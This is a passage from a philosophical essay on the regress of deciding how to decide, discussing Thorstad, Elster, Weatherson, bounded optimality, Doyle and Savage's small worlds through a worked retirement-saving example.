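His other main example is a mother who borrows too much. She is busy at work and preoccupied with paying for food, electricity and her children's education, so she gives little thought to the long-term cost of a loan. She can't repay it, and the family loses its home. Thorstad accepts that she divided her attention rationally. But he argues that taking the loan was irrational, because her family can blame her for it, and she would not be to blame if she had acted rationally.

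This example is less convincing than the bet. Many people would say that if she gave the loan as much thought as she reasonably could, her family may be angry about the result but shouldn't blame her. Someone who takes the indirect view can also accept that the loan was a bad choice, in the sense that another would have been better, but deny that it was irrational.

This dispute is partly about words. Both sides can agree that the retirement saver's amount fell $100 short of the best and that her quick method was worth using. They disagree about whether "irrational" means anything more than "not the best". Thorstad gives a case where the meaning has consequences. Someone might believe that it is unjust for people to lose their homes unless their own irrational choices caused the loss. On that view, the mother has a claim to help if her rationality is judged by her thinking, but not if it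 is judged by the loan itself. Thorstad recommends paying more attention to the thinking, which would get her housed, so in practice his position is close to Simon's.

### Elster's way of stopping

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) contains the most famous proposal for ending the regress early. As Thorstad reports it, the agent should decide at some level to stop deliberating and act by satisficing, which Elster considers fully rational. The saver could stop once she noticed that $4,000 leaves enough for the rent and puts something aside for her old age.

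Thorstad agrees that people should make decisions at some level without deliberating at the next one. But he says a solution has to argue for this, and he can't see how satisficing helps. Someone who acts without deliberating has no guarantee that the result will be satisfactory. Satisficing also tends to lead to further deliberation, for example about what counts as satisfactory.

Elster's defenders can answer both points. No method of saving for retirement is guaranteed to work, including the spreadsheet, so it seems enough that stopping usually turns out well. Thorstad says only that people can, and often do, set their standards by higher-order deliberation, but the regress arises only if they always do. The saver's standard comes from her rent, and she didn't have to deliberate about it.

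Thorstad has a separate objection to satisficing as a standard of rationality, using Michael Slote's example of a woman selling her house. She could get a higher price with no extra delay or risk, but she asks for a lower one that she considers satisfactory. Thorstad finds it hard to see how anyone could rationally turn down free money, since she could at least give it to charity. This seems right about the house, but Elster doesn't have to defend her choice. He proposes satisficing as a way to stop thinking, because thinking takes time and effort, whereas Slote stipulates that she would give up nothing to get the higher price.

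Elster and Thorstad still differ on how good a stopping point has to be. In the sampling example, an agent who accepts any method that nets at least $60 can draw one sample and stop, netting $67. Thorstad's standard requires the best rule, which nets $74.14. If finding that rule would cost her less than $7.14, she would do better to look for it. Otherwise, the two views lead to the same choice.

### A series that belongs to the modeller

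Thorstad also objects that the indirect theories treat agents as responding to long chains of problems, or even to the transfinite limits of those chains, which is far from a real decision-maker's situation. Lipman can reply that only the modeller has to think through the series. Thorstad can't easily reject this reply, because he doesn't expect agents to think through his own series either.

He could object instead that real agents don't have all the options in Lipman's series, which keeps growing only because the agent always has some new way of reducing her uncertainty. Lipman notes that the regress problem is easy to solve if she has no such options, and he sets this case aside as trivial. If Thorstad is right that people face only the first few levels, this case is the normal one from about D3 or D4 upwards. The saver may well doubt that she has a good way of choosing between methods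 and have no idea how to find out.

Who is right may not matter for predicting what the agent will do, because a modeller could include the missing options at an enormous cost and she would never choose them. It matters more for judging her. One can fairly say that she should have chosen a costly option if the stakes turned out to be high enough, but not that she should have chosen an option she never had.

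### Does she have to know that stopping is right?

Everyone stops deliberating at some finite level. The philosopher Hanti Lin takes this for granted in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) and says the problem is to explain what would make stopping rational. Holly Smith had earlier asked whether there is a regress problem, in the subtitle of *Deciding How to Decide* (1991).

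There is certainly a regress if a person can stop rationally only when she knows that it is right to stop. To know this, the saver would have to judge that comparing methods isn't worth $20 of her time, and that judgement belongs to D3. She would then have to know that she had thought enough about that judgement, which belongs to D4, and so on without end, so she could never begin.

A similar regress arises for beliefs, where every reason seems to need another reason behind it. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without any further reason. Infinitists hold that an endless chain of reasons can justify a belief, even though nobody could recite the whole chain. Both ideas apply to stopping deliberation. Perhaps some decisions to stop need no higher-order reason, or perhaps there is a good reason for stopping at every level and the saver doesn't have to go through them all.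 She doesn't need to know that she is right to stop on either view.

Weatherson takes an external view of this kind. He holds that a rational agent has to follow the best solution to F(P), the first problem in Conlisk's regress to include the cost of deliberation. She doesn't have to work out that solution or know that she is following it. She needs only dispositions that lead her to act in line with it, so she doesn't have to solve F²(P) or any later problem in the regress before she can act rationally.

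He offers several reasons for this. Someone who builds a machine with limited computing power will give it rules to follow, but won't necessarily give it the ability to reflect on them. Knight's boy can pick berries sensibly without drawing curves. Any finite creature that follows rules must follow some of them directly, without consulting another rule about how to apply them. Weatherson calls this one of the less controversial conclusions of the debates that began with Wittgenstein.

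A person might stop deliberating at the right point by accident. Two savers, for example, might both repeat last year's $4,000. The first would have reconsidered if her pay or her employer's contribution had changed, while the second would have repeated the amount regardless. This year nothing has changed, so they do the same thing. Weatherson can still distinguish them, because he asks for rules that track the right answer "non-accidentally", and only the first saver has such a rule, though she may never have put it into words.

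Weatherson also has to explain why the regress should end at F(P). He is not convinced by Conlisk's remark that the later problems are too convoluted to bother with. A problem can be awkward to state and still have serious consequences, and F²(P) may be harder to solve than P, so stopping at F(P) needs an argument. He develops one from a joke Conlisk makes about economists from Mars.

Human economists usually assume that people lack information but can calculate anything. The Martians assume the reverse. Let O be the problem of simply choosing the best option, I the operation of allowing for limited information, and F the operation of allowing for limited computation. Humans start from I(O), which is ordinary expected utility, and argue about whether to add F. Martians start from F(O) and argue about whether to add I. A conservative Martian could object that adding I leads to a regress, because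 the agent may also lack information about the new problem, so that one needs I², I³ and so on. Humans would find this unpersuasive. A person should maximise expected utility given the expectations she actually has, even if she isn't sure what they are. Weatherson thinks the same answer works for F. Each limitation goes in once, and the order shouldn't matter:

F(I(O)) = I(F(O))

Some philosophers do worry about a regress on the information side. Someone unsure which basic moral principles are true might follow a second-order principle for acting under that uncertainty, such as obeying the most probable one, and then be unsure about that principle too. Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, argues that the only way out is to accept at least one norm that applies to everybody, whatever they believe about norms, though it need not be a first-order norm. So this regress also seems to end in a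 norm that binds people whether or not they know it.

The parallel also leaves out that thinking about method is sometimes worth the effort. The agent with the fifteen-sample habit, for example, gains a great deal from such thinking. Weatherson's answer works best if "the best she can do, given that thinking costs something" covers all of her thinking, including any about method, in which case F² adds nothing further.

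### Problems that design has already settled

Russell and Subramanian judge artificial agents in just this all-inclusive way. Their idea, bounded optimality, applies to the agent's whole program. Take a machine M and a range of environments E that it will have to deal with, and let V(p, M, E) be the average utility that results when M runs program p in those environments. The bounded-optimal program is

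p\* = argmax V(p, M, E)

where p ranges over all the programs that M can run. The clock keeps running during everything the program does. If the program spends time thinking about how to think, that time already counts against it, so this measure doesn't leave out a cost that a further level would have to subtract.

The two savers can serve as an example if each of them is a program. Suppose that in one year out of five something important changes, and that repeating last year's amount is then worth only $400, while the spreadsheet still nets $750. (These figures are invented too.)

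| Program | Average yearly value |
|---|---|
| Always repeat last year's amount | $720 |
| Always use the spreadsheet | $750 |
| Spend $5 worth of time checking for changes, and use the spreadsheet only if there are any | $785 |

The third program is the best of the three, and it contains a small part of D2 because it chooses between methods. But it doesn't have to represent D2 as a problem or evaluate whether checking is worthwhile. Whether a bounded-optimal program contains one level of deliberation or four depends only on which performs best within the agent's computational limits.

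Design spares the agent the higher-level decision problems, but someone or something else still has to find the program. A designer with limited time has to decide which programs to compare and how long to search, so the series of problems begins again for her. Evolution can supply a program without deliberation, and so can learning if there is enough feedback, though someone saving for retirement gets hardly any.

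In *Mental Constitutions and Limited Rationality*, Doyle (1989) considers agents that rule out some of their own reasoning in advance. An agent's constitution is a set of restrictions on the beliefs, preferences and intentions it can have. These restrictions can make the agent less rational by excluding the state of mind that would be best at the moment. They can also help, because what is rational in the short run often isn't in the long run, and working out the long-run consequences again at every choice takes a lot of reasoning. Doyle's example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens but not go to them.

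The saver could do something similar by having her employer put $500 a month into her pension, with no changes allowed until January. For the rest of the year she can't choose the amount, so on Thorstad's test she doesn't face D0, let alone D2. But she did face the question of whether to make the arrangement. Doyle distinguishes constitutions an agent can't change from those it can amend for its own purposes. If the law had fixed her contribution, she would never have faced that question. If she can cancel the arrangement at any time, she faces it all year, although she may rarely think of it.

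People are mostly in the second position. A chess program that always searches eight plies deep doesn't face the question of how deep to search, because its programmer fixed the depth. A person who habitually repeats last year's pension contribution can read an article about pensions and start choosing the amount differently. She can still deliberate about her method, though her habit may be a good reason not to.

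### How much of the world to put into D0

An agent can also simplify a problem by leaving out facts about the world instead of levels of deliberation. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage argued that someone who took the proverb "look before you leap" to its logical extreme would have to choose one detailed policy for her whole life, taking into account everything that might happen. He thought this was ridiculous, since people can't do it even for a game of chess. In practice they follow the opposite proverb, "you can cross that bridge when you come to it", and deal with one small, isolated part of their lives at a time.

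In Savage's small worlds, each state combines many states of the full world. The saver's small world might have only two states, "markets do well" and "markets do badly", each covering many possibilities for her health, her job and the price of bread. Combining these possibilities does no harm if separating them wouldn't change what she does, but leaving out an employer who matches her contributions does a lot of harm. Savage had no general rule for choosing a small world and believed it was a matter of judgement and experience. This choice seems to be a D2 problem that people solve without a theory.

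Weatherson has a more useful example, in which a shopper called David buys a can of chickpeas, a bottle of milk and a carton of eggs at $5 each. David takes the nearest can that isn't leaking or badly dented, reads the date on the milk, and opens the carton to look for cracked eggs. The same amount is at stake each time, but he can check the eggs by lifting a lid, while he can do almost nothing to find out whether a can that looks fine has gone bad. Weatherson concludes that David should use a simplified model of the shop in which undamaged cans are certainly safe. David knows that this model is false, but a more accurate one, in which the cans are 99.999% likely to be safe, would take more trouble and lead to the same purchase.

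Whether to leave out a risk therefore depends only partly on its size. Suppose 2% of egg cartons contain enough broken eggs to be worthless. Looking saves David 10 cents on average, so he should look if he values the time it takes at less than that. If only 0.5% of cartons were worthless, looking would still save him 2.5 cents, and lifting a lid takes a second or two. Similarly, the saver can leave out the chance that her country will abolish pensions if she could do nothing to prepare for it. She should still ask whether her employer has changed its contribution, because she can find out with one email.

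Treating risks one at a time like this misses their combined probability. If the saver ignores a thousand independent risks, each with a one in ten thousand chance of happening, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one will happen. She may be unable to do anything about any particular risk, but an emergency fund would help with most of them. A model that sets all their probabilities to zero gives her no reason to keep such a fund.

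Leaving out remote consequences is harder to justify, because they may matter most. The saver's money might help to finance a factory, which might change who meets whom, who is born, and what those people and their descendants do for centuries. These effects could matter far more than her comfort in old age, and she has no idea whether saving more would make them better or worse. Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen discuss this predicament in *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020), since it threatens to paralyse people or to demand an impossible amount of thought about everyday choices. Their solution distinguishes rational actions from rational ways of deciding. A heuristic that simplifies or ignores long-term effects can be a rational way to decide, even though those effects bear on which action is best.

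Combined with level separation, this has the odd implication that the saver's method may be perfectly rational even though nobody can tell whether saving $4,000 was, because that depends on effects nobody can estimate. An indirect theorist would say that saving $4,000 was rational because the method was.

The defence also requires her to be completely clueless. Suppose that, by her own values, the remote effects are worth $1 million if she chooses the better amount and minus $1 million if she chooses the worse one. An hour's thought is then worth $20 if it raises her chance of picking the better amount from 50% to 50.001%, and nothing if the chance stays at exactly 50%.
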